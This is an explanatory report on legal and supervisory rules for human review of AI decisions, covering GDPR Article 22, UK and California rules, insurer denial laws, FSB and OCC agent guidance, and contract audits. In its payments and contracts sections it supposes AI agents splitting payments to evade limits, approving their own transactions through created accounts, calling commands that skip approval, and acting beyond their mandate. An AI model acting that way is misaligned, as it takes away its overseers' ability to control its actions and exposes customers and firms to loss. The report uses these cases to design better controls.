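The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because Article 22 wouldn't cover SCHUFA, and the lender, though closer to the decision, usually couldn't explain how SCHUFA had produced the score.

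The ruling makes a human signature at the lender a much weaker defense for the credit agency, but it doesn't define how much reliance on the score is too much. A log showing that officers followed the score in 998 of 1,000 cases would be evidence that they drew strongly on it, but they might have checked every file and found the score right. To show that, the lender would need a record of what else the officers read and why they agreed with the score.

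The Court added a right to an explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. The reviewer who handles a complaint needs that account too, or they can't tell whether the customer has found a mistake.

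#### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Lenders would gain legal certainty, but applicants would find it harder to argue that automation had been unnecessary.

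EU member states, negotiating through the Council, appear to have resisted changes to the structure of Article 22 of the GDPR. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi reported that a compromise text appeared to have dropped these changes. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* described a later version with a recital stating that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions.

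The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the changes to the GDPR and lists none to Article 22. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, which is expected in February 2027 according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

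### The UK permits more automated decisions

The UK has already relaxed its limits on fully automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A company may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect a person, without showing that it needs to or asking for consent. The old restrictions largely survive for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

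In return, the company must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A UK lender can therefore let an agent refuse a loan with nobody on duty, but someone must be able to reconsider the refusal if the applicant objects. If the lender removed the officer's approval screen, it would still need a screen for these objections.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the company reached the decision through profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, advises in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They need the authority and competence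 to go against it, and they should weigh all the available data and any other relevant factors. The regulator put this guidance under review after the 2025 Act passed, so a company should check for a newer version before designing a screen around its wording.

### California defines human involvement

California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare.

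The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the company uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

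If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but California's privacy agency removed that phrase in 2025. A tool that recommends refusing a loan is therefore outside California's rules if the loan officer reviewing it meets the conditions, but the same tool will be classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

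A company that does use the technology to decide must notify people beforehand, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer. That reviewer must understand the output, consider what the person submits and have the authority to overturn the decision.

The rules apply to fewer lenders than their wording suggests, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That includes most data from loans for personal or household purposes. The California law also exempts much of the information in credit reports. The rules are more likely to apply to a loan to someone who runs a small business.

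### Health insurance reserves refusals for clinicians

Rules for health insurers are much stricter about who may refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

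The law also bars insurers from using software that relies solely on data about groups of patients. For example, an insurer can't refuse a fifth day in hospital to someone with an infected wound just because most patients leave after four. A clinician's screen would therefore need to include the patient's own records.

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans under the US health programme mainly for older people, must also have a health professional with relevant expertise review any refusal based on medical necessity before they issue it. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

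Where a law requires only a clinician's decision, a clinician can sign refusals in bulk, as ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna did. Arizona's wording addresses this weakness. California's duty to consider the patient's history makes such a signature unlawful, but to enforce it, a regulator would have to discover that nobody had opened the file.

### Why an agent may approve what it may not refuse

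Insurers can generally let software approve treatment even where only a clinician may refuse it. SB 1120's ban on software acting alone mentions only denials, delays and modifications. Another sentence in the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which, read strictly, could include approvals, but that sentence refers to an older provision about who may deny or modify a request.

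The different treatment makes sense because different people bear the losses. If an agent wrongly approves a $2,000 scan, the insurer pays and has good reason to correct the agent. If it wrongly refuses the scan, the patient may go without a diagnosis, but the insurer saves $2,000 and its cost formula would count the mistake as a gain. Patients can appeal, but some will be too ill to do so and others will assume that the insurer was right.

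Automatic approvals also save clinicians' time. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and its agent can safely approve 850 of them, clinicians only have to read the other 150, and the patients whose requests the agent approves don't have to wait.

However, if clinicians receive only the requests that the agent wouldn't approve, every file comes with an implied recommendation to refuse, even when the screen doesn't display one. The insurer could reduce this effect by mixing in some requests that the agent would have approved, without marking them, but the patients who made those requests would wait longer.

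Approvals can also cause harm. A patient may undergo an unnecessary operation, and a borrower may get a loan they can't repay. The GDPR and the UK and California rules on automated decisions can also cover approvals if their effects are significant enough. But these rules rely heavily on people to object, and someone who has just received a loan rarely asks for a human review.

### One loan refusal under four sets of rules

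Suppose a florist who trades under her own name applies for a loan of 15,000 to buy a delivery van. An agent reads her bank statements, obtains a credit score and proposes a refusal because her income fell for three months. The statements also show an insurance payment for a flood that closed her shop, but the agent's summary doesn't mention the payment. The table shows what the loan officer would need for this case in each place.

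| Rules | Must a person act before the refusal? | What the officer's screen would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | No, but someone must be able to intervene | An explanation of the score and the agent's known weaknesses, a reminder about over-reliance, and controls to override the refusal and stop the agent |
| GDPR | Yes, unless an exception allows a solely automated decision | The bank statements and other relevant data, and a control to grant the loan. If an exception applies, the florist's objection and the reasons for the refusal |
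| UK | No, unless the decision uses sensitive data and no exception applies | After an objection, her comments, the full file and a control to reverse the refusal |
| California, by 1 January 2027 | No, if the lender offers an opt-out or a human appeal | On appeal, the agent's output with guidance on how to read it, anything she submits and a control to overturn the refusal |

A lender operating in all of these places could build one screen that opens with the bank statements, then shows the score and the agent's reasons, and makes granting the loan as easy as refusing it. The officer should also record the reason for the decision. In the EU, that record would help show that the lender hadn't simply followed the score. If it had, the credit agency's calculation could itself count as a decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

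The purpose of the loan matters too. If the florist wanted a family car, most of her data would probably fall outside California's rules. In the EU, she would gain the right to ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment involved automated processing, even if an officer had made the decision. These rights come from the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026.

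An officer who reads the statements may notice the insurer's payment, ask about the flood and grant the loan, while one who reads only the summary will probably refuse it. The second officer's review would fall short of the GDPR's standard for meaningful involvement, but the lender's log might look the same in both cases, and none of the four sets of rules specifies a catch rate that officers must reach.

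## What financial supervisors expect before an AI agent acts alone

If a bank's agent sends $200,000 to the wrong company, most of the laws on loan refusals and medical claims don't apply, because the agent hasn't made a decision about an individual. Such mistakes still concern financial supervisors, the authorities that inspect banks, insurers and other financial firms and can make them fix weak controls. Several supervisors have published advice on when an agent may act alone. Very little of this advice is binding, and most of it leaves each firm to decide which actions need approval.

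Few AI systems in finance made decisions entirely on their own before agents became common. In their 2024 survey of UK firms, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey counted uses rather than decisions, so a card-fraud filter that blocks payments by itself would count once, though it may make more decisions in a day than a bank's loan officers make in a year.

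### What the Financial Stability Board proposed in June

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding on them or the firms they supervise. On 10 June 2026 it published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), with a menu of 12 practices. The FSB says these are not an international standard, though it strongly encourages boards and senior managers to consult them. The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

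The tenth practice is human oversight that suits the materiality (how much the use matters to the firm), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The FSB calls oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is a useful addition to competence and authority, which data protection law already covers. A payments clerk whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a reason to approve everything. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. To use them, the bank would have to find out which approvals were wrong.

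It also calls for firms to track when people override the system, look for patterns, and use them to improve both the system and the review. The staff who monitor a system after launch should not be the people who built it.

The FSB says that human approval of every decision might suit work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, it instead suggests a human in command. Firms can prohibit some actions and require approval for others, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original task. They can also restrict the agent's contact with outside systems until they are confident that it is safe. AI may do some of the monitoring, but the firm and its staff remain accountable.

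#### Controls on payments

The FSB is most specific about agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. It suggests human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a certain value, an audit trail, and limits on direct access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment. It doesn't specify the value.

A second approver helps only by catching errors the first one missed. In the earlier contract example, a reviewer who catches 60% of bad contracts leaves an average loss of $4,000 per contract. A second review would cost about $840, including the cost of good contracts it wrongly blocked, so it would pay for itself if it caught at least 21% of the remaining bad ones. A second reviewer who read each contract independently and caught 60% of those would prevent $2,400 of that loss, but one who saw a colleague's signature and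 assumed the colleague had read the contract might prevent none of it.

Banks traditionally use dual authorisation against fraud, because a dishonest employee then needs an accomplice. It works against an agent only if the agent can't supply both approvals. The FSB describes a scenario from the UK's Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group in which an attacker uses agentic AI to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts. An agent that can create staff accounts could use one to give the second approval.

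An agent could stay under a limit on single payments by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. The bank would also need a limit on the daily total, and probably one on the total to each recipient.

Keeping the agent out of the payment system is a stronger safeguard than an approval gate, because an agent with access can send money if someone sets up the gate badly. Without access, the agent can only prepare the payment for an employee to send. This brings back some of the manual work that the bank bought the agent to avoid, and the employee may still send the payment without checking the invoice.

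#### Checks for rubber-stamping

The FSB suggests that firms analyse how their reviewers behave. Firms could investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals without changes (rubber-stamping), as well as overrides that suggest the agent is badly misaligned with what the firm wants.

A high approval rate can be a reason to investigate whether a reviewer is checking payments, but it can't settle the question. If an agent gets 0.3% of payments wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 55% chance of approving 200 in a row. A reviewer who approves everything without opening an invoice would have the same record. To tell the two apart, the bank could plant false payments or check whether the reviewer opened the supporting documents.

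### What the FSB changed in October

The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026, with stronger recommendations on agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for approval. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and agents' distinct risks. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) that oversight still depends on the five factors from the June draft. The final version is no more binding than the draft.

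A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that makes the agent stop and ask for approval. A bank might require approval when a payment goes to a new recipient, when a supplier has changed its bank details in the past week, or when the day's payments pass $100,000. The June draft had suggested approval at "appropriate checkpoints" but did not specify who would decide what was appropriate, or when. Software can enforce a written trigger, and an auditor can count how often the agent should have stopped to ask but didn't.

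Written triggers also don't rely on the agent's judgement of its own reliability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models often overestimate their accuracy and differ widely in how willing they are to act. But a trigger catches only situations someone anticipated. If a fraudster took over a long-standing supplier's email account and sent a normal-looking invoice for goods that never arrived, none of the three triggers would stop the payment.

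The FSB also removed its June suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals unexpectedly.

This change is sensible because many controls on employees rely on common sense. A bank may give a new clerk a payment limit of $50,000 and raise it after a year of good work. The clerk knows that splitting a $90,000 invoice into two payments defeats the purpose of the limit. An agent told to pay every invoice by Friday might split it, since each payment is within the limit.

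A good record is also weaker evidence for an agent than for a clerk. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change, especially when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank that raised an agent's limit after a good year should reconsider that limit before connecting the agent to another system. The bank can still give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, as the June draft recommended, without thinking of the agent as a member of staff.

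### US model-risk guidance leaves agents out

American banks have long followed guidance on model risk, the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the main guidance, which dated from 2011. The new version doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which the OCC (2026) calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for departing from it. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

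Banks still need controls on the agents they run, despite the exclusion. Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, a software vendor's blog post, quotes a passage saying that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls on excluded tools. That gives a bank little help in deciding what controls a particular payment needs. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about agents on their own.

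The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude deterministic rule-based processes, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. A program that automatically pays every invoice matching a purchase order could therefore fall outside the guidance because it is too simple. An advanced agent doing the same job also falls outside it, because such agents are too new, even though either system can send money to the wrong account.

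### The OCC's graduated controls

The OCC, which supervises national banks and federal savings associations, addressed agents in a bulletin on 4 November 2026. *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework to support examiners, the staff who inspect banks. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary business software as well as the most advanced models. The OCC prepared the text with AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

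The main principle is that controls could become stronger as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC (2026) says higher-consequence uses may warrant measures such as tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. Mayer Brown infers in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that lighter controls may be enough where a failure would cause no significant harm.

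In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank that assigned its reviewers to the most advanced systems could therefore leave the riskier agent unreviewed. If the simple agent has the wrong account number for a supplier, it will send every payment for that supplier to the wrong place until someone notices. The sophisticated model may invent a figure in a memo, but a colleague can correct it before anyone acts on it.

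This comparison assumes that someone reads the draft. If the model drafts a contract and a director signs it unread, the model has in effect set the terms, even though it never had permission to start a transaction.

#### How much force the framework has

The OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards or new supervisory expectations. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks don't have to assess themselves against the framework, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

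Banks will probably pay attention anyway. Another law firm, Jones Day, notes in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) that examiners may refer to the framework during inspections. An examiner couldn't fault a bank merely for departing from the framework, but could ask why nobody approves its agent's large payments. The bank would have to answer under its existing duties to manage operational, compliance and credit risk, which the OCC hasn't relaxed.

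The OCC illustrates the principle with four risk tiers. Jones Day describes Tier 4, the lowest, as covering tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The OCC prescribes no fixed controls for the tiers and no scoring formula, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The firm expects examiners to look more closely at payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds (blocks on suspicious payments).

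#### When the OCC counts a review as substantive

The OCC's framework covers both human-in-the-loop controls, where a person approves each action, and human-on-the-loop controls, where a person monitors the agent and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely people are involved. High volume strengthens the case for monitoring over individual approval. But an agent making 10,000 small payments can repeat the same mistake 10,000 times, so the bank would need an automatic limit that stops the agent before the total grows large.

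Greenberg Traurig reports that a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or halt an action, and that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight. An employee who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* concludes that doing little more than clicking a button won't necessarily count as meaningful oversight.

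The framework lets a bank use the degree of human oversight to classify a system's risk. The bank could therefore put a payment agent in a lower tier and test it less because it has an approver, even if the approver reads nothing. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, adding a human approver doesn't change a system's risk class. A bank could avoid the problem in the same way by first classifying the agent as if nobody reviewed its work, then giving the reviewer credit for the share of errors the reviewer catches in tests.

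The OCC's suggestions on an agent's purpose are more useful for designing a review screen. Mayer Brown reports that a bank may list, in testable terms, which actions the agent can take alone and which need review or approval. The bank may then treat any action outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. In the firm's example, a customer-service agent may answer account inquiries but not waive fees. If it waives a $35 fee for a customer who deserved a refund, the result is fair, but it shows that the bank's limit doesn't work.

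### Lists and proportionate rules in other countries

The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI is more specific than the OCC's framework because it names functions that need human participation or oversight. An inspector can easily check compliance with a list of functions, and a bank can't argue that its agent is too reliable to need oversight. However, a list groups tasks by function, and two tasks in the same function may carry very different risks. An agent can also combine several harmless tasks into a harmful one.

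Singapore relies more on proportionate controls. Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) urge firms to match controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB. MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk.

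MAS also has a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which Pan describes as more detailed guidance on authorising agents' actions, recording them and escalating them to people. Its controls apply to individual actions while the agent is working, not just to the decision to launch it. They could also change with conditions, for instance by lowering an agent's payment limit during a wave of fraud. Banks may not be ready for this, as a senior executive at a global bank told Pan that adjusting an agent's mandate as conditions shift was a difficult question that needed more analysis.

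In the UK, the FCA has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing special ones, and its October 2026 paper gives examples of good practice. These examples don't bind firms, but the existing rules do, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank whose agent wrongly froze thousands of accounts couldn't defend itself by saying that no rule required a person to approve each freeze.

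### The factors that decide who reviews what

The FSB and the OCC largely agree on what makes an agent's action risky, but they emphasise different factors. The last column applies each factor to a hypothetical payment agent.

| Factor | FSB | OCC | What would raise the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consequence | Covered by materiality and risk | The main basis for stronger controls | The agent can send $200,000 instead of $200 |
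| Reversibility | Not named in the oversight practice | Named | The recipient can withdraw the money at once |
| Autonomy | Named | Named, along with the scope of permissions | The agent chooses the recipient and the amount |
| Customer impact | Extra controls for customers' funds | Named | The money comes from a customer's account |
| Explainability | Named | Named | Nobody can trace the payment to an invoice |
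| Complexity | Named | Considered, but technical sophistication matters less than consequences | Several agents share the job |

The OCC is right to treat reversibility separately. A bank may be able to recover a large payment to a regular supplier by asking for it back, while a smaller transfer to a criminal may be beyond recovery within minutes. A value limit alone would send only the supplier payment to a reviewer.

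Neither text gives the factors weights, so a bank has to decide what to do when they conflict. The cost formula can help with consequence and reversibility, because both affect the loss from a wrong action. But as with loan refusals, the bank must count its customers' losses as well as its own.

The FSB's approach implies closer oversight of systems that are difficult to explain, but reviewers are least able to judge the output of those systems. If an agent proposes to release a fraud hold and can't show why, a second reviewer will have no more information than the first. The FSB suggests choosing a more explainable system where appropriate and feasible, or adding other controls. For fraud holds, a low limit on the payments the agent can release would probably protect customers better than another approval.

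### The case against prescriptive rules

Large financial firms want supervisors to keep these texts flexible. In its July response to the FSB's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked for an approach based on principles, proportionate to risk and neutral about technology. It opposed turning the FSB's practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can create risks. For example, a bank that waits for a person to check every suspicious card payment may stop fraud too late.

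The FSB's approval threshold shows why flexibility has some merit. If supervisors everywhere set it at $50,000, a small lender's transfers might never reach it, while a global bank would have to approve thousands of routine transfers a day. Its reviewers would then have less time for the unusual ones.

Review can also be expensive. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, compared with 20–25% for tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. Halving oversight costs would therefore cut the agent's variable costs by more than a third. The figures describe one kind of agent, and Pan's employer sells technology to companies that build agents, but these costs explain why banks resist broad approval requirements.

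However, flexibility also benefits careless banks. A bank that pays for careful review has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and the difference in review may not show until something goes wrong. Broad principles also leave careful banks unsure what an examiner will accept, which was the complaint about the April guidance. A fixed rule would reduce both problems, but a bank could meet it with an approver who doesn't read what they approve.

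Supervisors could instead let each bank set its own threshold and ask for evidence that the review works. Pan opposes applying approval too broadly and argues that a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls. He accepts that some checkpoints may be needed for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. A bank that requires approval for payments above $50,000 would then have to show how many false payments its approvers had stopped in tests. If the bank had never tested them, an examiner could treat the agent as acting alone.

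## Approving large contracts

Contract law rarely requires a person to read a contract before it binds a company, so an AI procurement agent can commit its owner to years of payments on terms that nobody has seen. Most large companies still require a person to approve these contracts, mainly because they have their own rules about who may spend money and auditors check whether those rules work.

### Contracts that nobody has read

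Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute on electronic contracts, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. The article also includes the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Commercial Code in the legal framework.

In UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts for someone without a person checking each step. Section 14, published in Minnesota as the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person, such as a salesperson who clicks a button knowing that this will complete the order. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms. Section 14 is more than two decades older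 than today's AI agents, but nothing in it limits it to simple programs.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took the same position in July 2024, when it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its accompanying guide that a separate law or the parties' own agreement can still require human involvement.

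### When an agent commits the company by mistake

Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the parties can agree on who an automated system's output is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to whoever used the system to produce it. A court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company can't disown its agent's action merely because it didn't know what the agent was doing or didn't expect the result.

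UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a company bears the risk of what its automated system produces. But under Article 8, an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action by the system if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

Suppose a drug maker buys about 10,000 glass vials a month from a supplier, and one day its agent orders 10 million. The supplier ought to realise that something has gone wrong, so where Article 8 applies, the drug maker could probably escape the order. Now suppose the supplier proposes a clause limiting its own liability to a very small sum, and the agent accepts it. The supplier got the answer it hoped for and has no particular reason to suspect a mistake, so the drug maker would probably be bound by the clause.

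Article 8 is therefore most useful against absurd mistakes, which a simple limit on quantity would have stopped anyway. It does little about bad terms that look plausible, which take a careful reader to find. The drug maker could still try the general law on mistake, or bring a claim against the firm that supplied the agent, but either would cost more than reading the clause.

An internal spending limit also gives little protection against a supplier that doesn't know about it. The Model Law does not change the law of agency, so the result may depend on national rules about apparent authority, the power that an outsider reasonably believes someone to have. A company can reduce this risk by telling its suppliers about the limit, for example by stating in its framework agreements that any contract above $1 million binds it only after a named officer has signed. *ELI Model Contractual Terms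 on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of model terms for automated contracts between businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

### Why companies keep an approver

A company's board usually holds the power to commit the company's money and delegates some of that power through delegation-of-authority limits, which determine who answers for a commitment. In the drug maker's case, buyers might be able to commit up to $25,000, the procurement director up to $1 million and the chief financial officer up to $5 million. Anything larger would be a board-reserved matter, which only the board can decide.

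Segregation of duties is a separate control that stops one person or system from both starting and approving a transaction. An agent breaks it if the agent drafts a contract and can also call the approval command. Two agents also break it if one employee directs both, because that employee could instruct one to propose a contract and the other to approve it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives companies listed in the US a further reason. Their managers must assess internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. Auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The standard defines internal control to include reasonable assurance that the company spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management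 and directors".

That wording doesn't require a person to approve each contract. The chief financial officer could authorise a class of small renewals in advance and let software apply the conditions. AS 2201 treats an automated control as generally less risky than one that relies on an individual, if the company's general controls over its IT systems are effective.

The audit is also narrower than many managers assume, since it concerns only whether the company's accounts are right. If the drug maker signs a terrible supply contract with proper authority and records it correctly, the auditor may have nothing to report. Sales contracts matter more to the audit because a clause that lets the customer return the goods can change when the seller is allowed to record the revenue.

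### What an auditor needs before relying on a review

An auditor who wants to rely on a manager's review has to test its design and its operation. To test the design, the auditor considers whether the review would prevent or detect significant errors if capable people carried it out as planned. The auditor then tests the operation by checking whether the review was carried out that way and whether the reviewer had "the necessary authority and competence". A director who has the authority to approve an $800,000 contract but doesn't know what its indemnity clause means would lack the necessary competence if the review was supposed to cover that clause.

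AS 2201 ranks the available tests by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily give. For a contract review, they would look like this, from weakest to strongest:

1. Ask the director how the review works.
2. Watch the director carry out a review.
3. Inspect the documents, such as a contract with the director's notes and questions.
4. Repeat the review on the same contract and compare the results.

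Asking people about a review is never enough on its own to show that it works. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns auditors that checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. Auditors also can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. The alert is staff guidance, not a rule.

The alert also explains what makes a review precise enough to rely on. A review meant to prevent or detect errors is generally more precise than one that only explains differences, and a regular, detailed check is more precise than an occasional check of totals. A director who receives a monthly total of signed contracts therefore provides a weaker control than one who compares each contract with the company's standard terms.

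In another of the alert's examples, a manager's review uses data from a computer system, and the auditor might test the review together with the IT controls that keep the data complete and accurate. An agent's summary of a contract is data of this kind. If the director reads only the summary, the auditor has good reason to want evidence that summaries don't leave clauses out. Such evidence is harder to provide for a language model than for a fixed report, because the model may summarise 90 contracts properly and drop a clause from the next.

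### Controls that exist only in the screen

An approval limit works only if the software enforces it on the route the agent uses. Stone, Pledger and Heiken of PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, argue in *The Gatekeeper is leaving* (2026) that many companies can't assume this. They write that business software has often enforced data checks, approval routing and the order of steps in the screen, and that companies paid for these features as part of the user experience without noticing how much they relied on them.

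A purchasing page might keep its "Send" button disabled until the director has approved the contract. If that rule exists only on the page, the command behind the button will accept an unapproved contract. An agent that calls the command directly skips the approval without breaking into anything, and may get no sign that the rule exists.

Stone and colleagues base this on what happens when companies connect other programs directly to their accounting systems. Transactions the screen would have caught go in unchecked, approvals don't happen, and months later the records don't match. They call this a natural experiment, but they don't say how many cases there were or name any company. PwC also sells advice on controls, so it benefits if readers are worried. Still, the flaw they describe is a familiar design mistake, and a company can easily check for it.

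Stone and colleagues propose enforcing each control everywhere the action can start, whether through a screen, an API, an agent, a batch job or a direct change to the database. The company then has to test each control by attempting the action, since the settings only show what should happen. In a test copy of its purchasing system, the drug maker could try to submit a $2 million contract without approval through each of those five routes. It could then repeat the test with an approval from the agent's own account. Every attempt should fail.

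Passing these tests once isn't enough, because employees can now have an AI model write a new API in minutes. Stone and colleagues want companies to register every tool and prompt that can start a transaction, with an owner, an approved purpose and a way to retire it. They also warn that if an agent logs in through a shared service account, the record shows only "SYSTEM" as the author of a contract.

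Auditors may be slow to notice these gaps. According to Stone and colleagues, the major audit firms have recently tightened their methods so that staff test controls through the screen. AS 2201 recommends a similar exercise, in which the auditor follows a transaction from start to finish using the same technology as the company's personnel. If employees use the screen for 50 contracts a year and an agent sends 950 through an API, an auditor who follows only the employees' route will miss 95% of the contracts. But auditors must also understand how transactions start and who authorises them, so they have good reason to follow the agent's route too.

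### How well AI reviews contracts

Even when the approval step works and a contract reaches an approver, the approver may still depend on an agent to read it. Tests suggest that AI tools are good at finding a particular passage but less reliable at deciding what to change.

In February 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared legal AI products with lawyers who worked without AI and did not know they were part of a study. In redlining (marking proposed changes in a contract), the lawyers scored 79.7%, Harvey Assistant 65.0% and Vincent AI 53.6%. In extracting information from documents, the best tool scored 75.1% and the lawyers 71.1%. An AI model did the scoring, and vendors could withdraw their products from a task before publication, so the results may overstate how well the remaining tools perform.

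In that study, the tools often stopped after finding one relevant clause. When asked for all the text on disclaimers of warranties, every tool found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all three. This type of error matters a great deal for approvals because a director who saw one correctly quoted clause would have no obvious reason to look for more.

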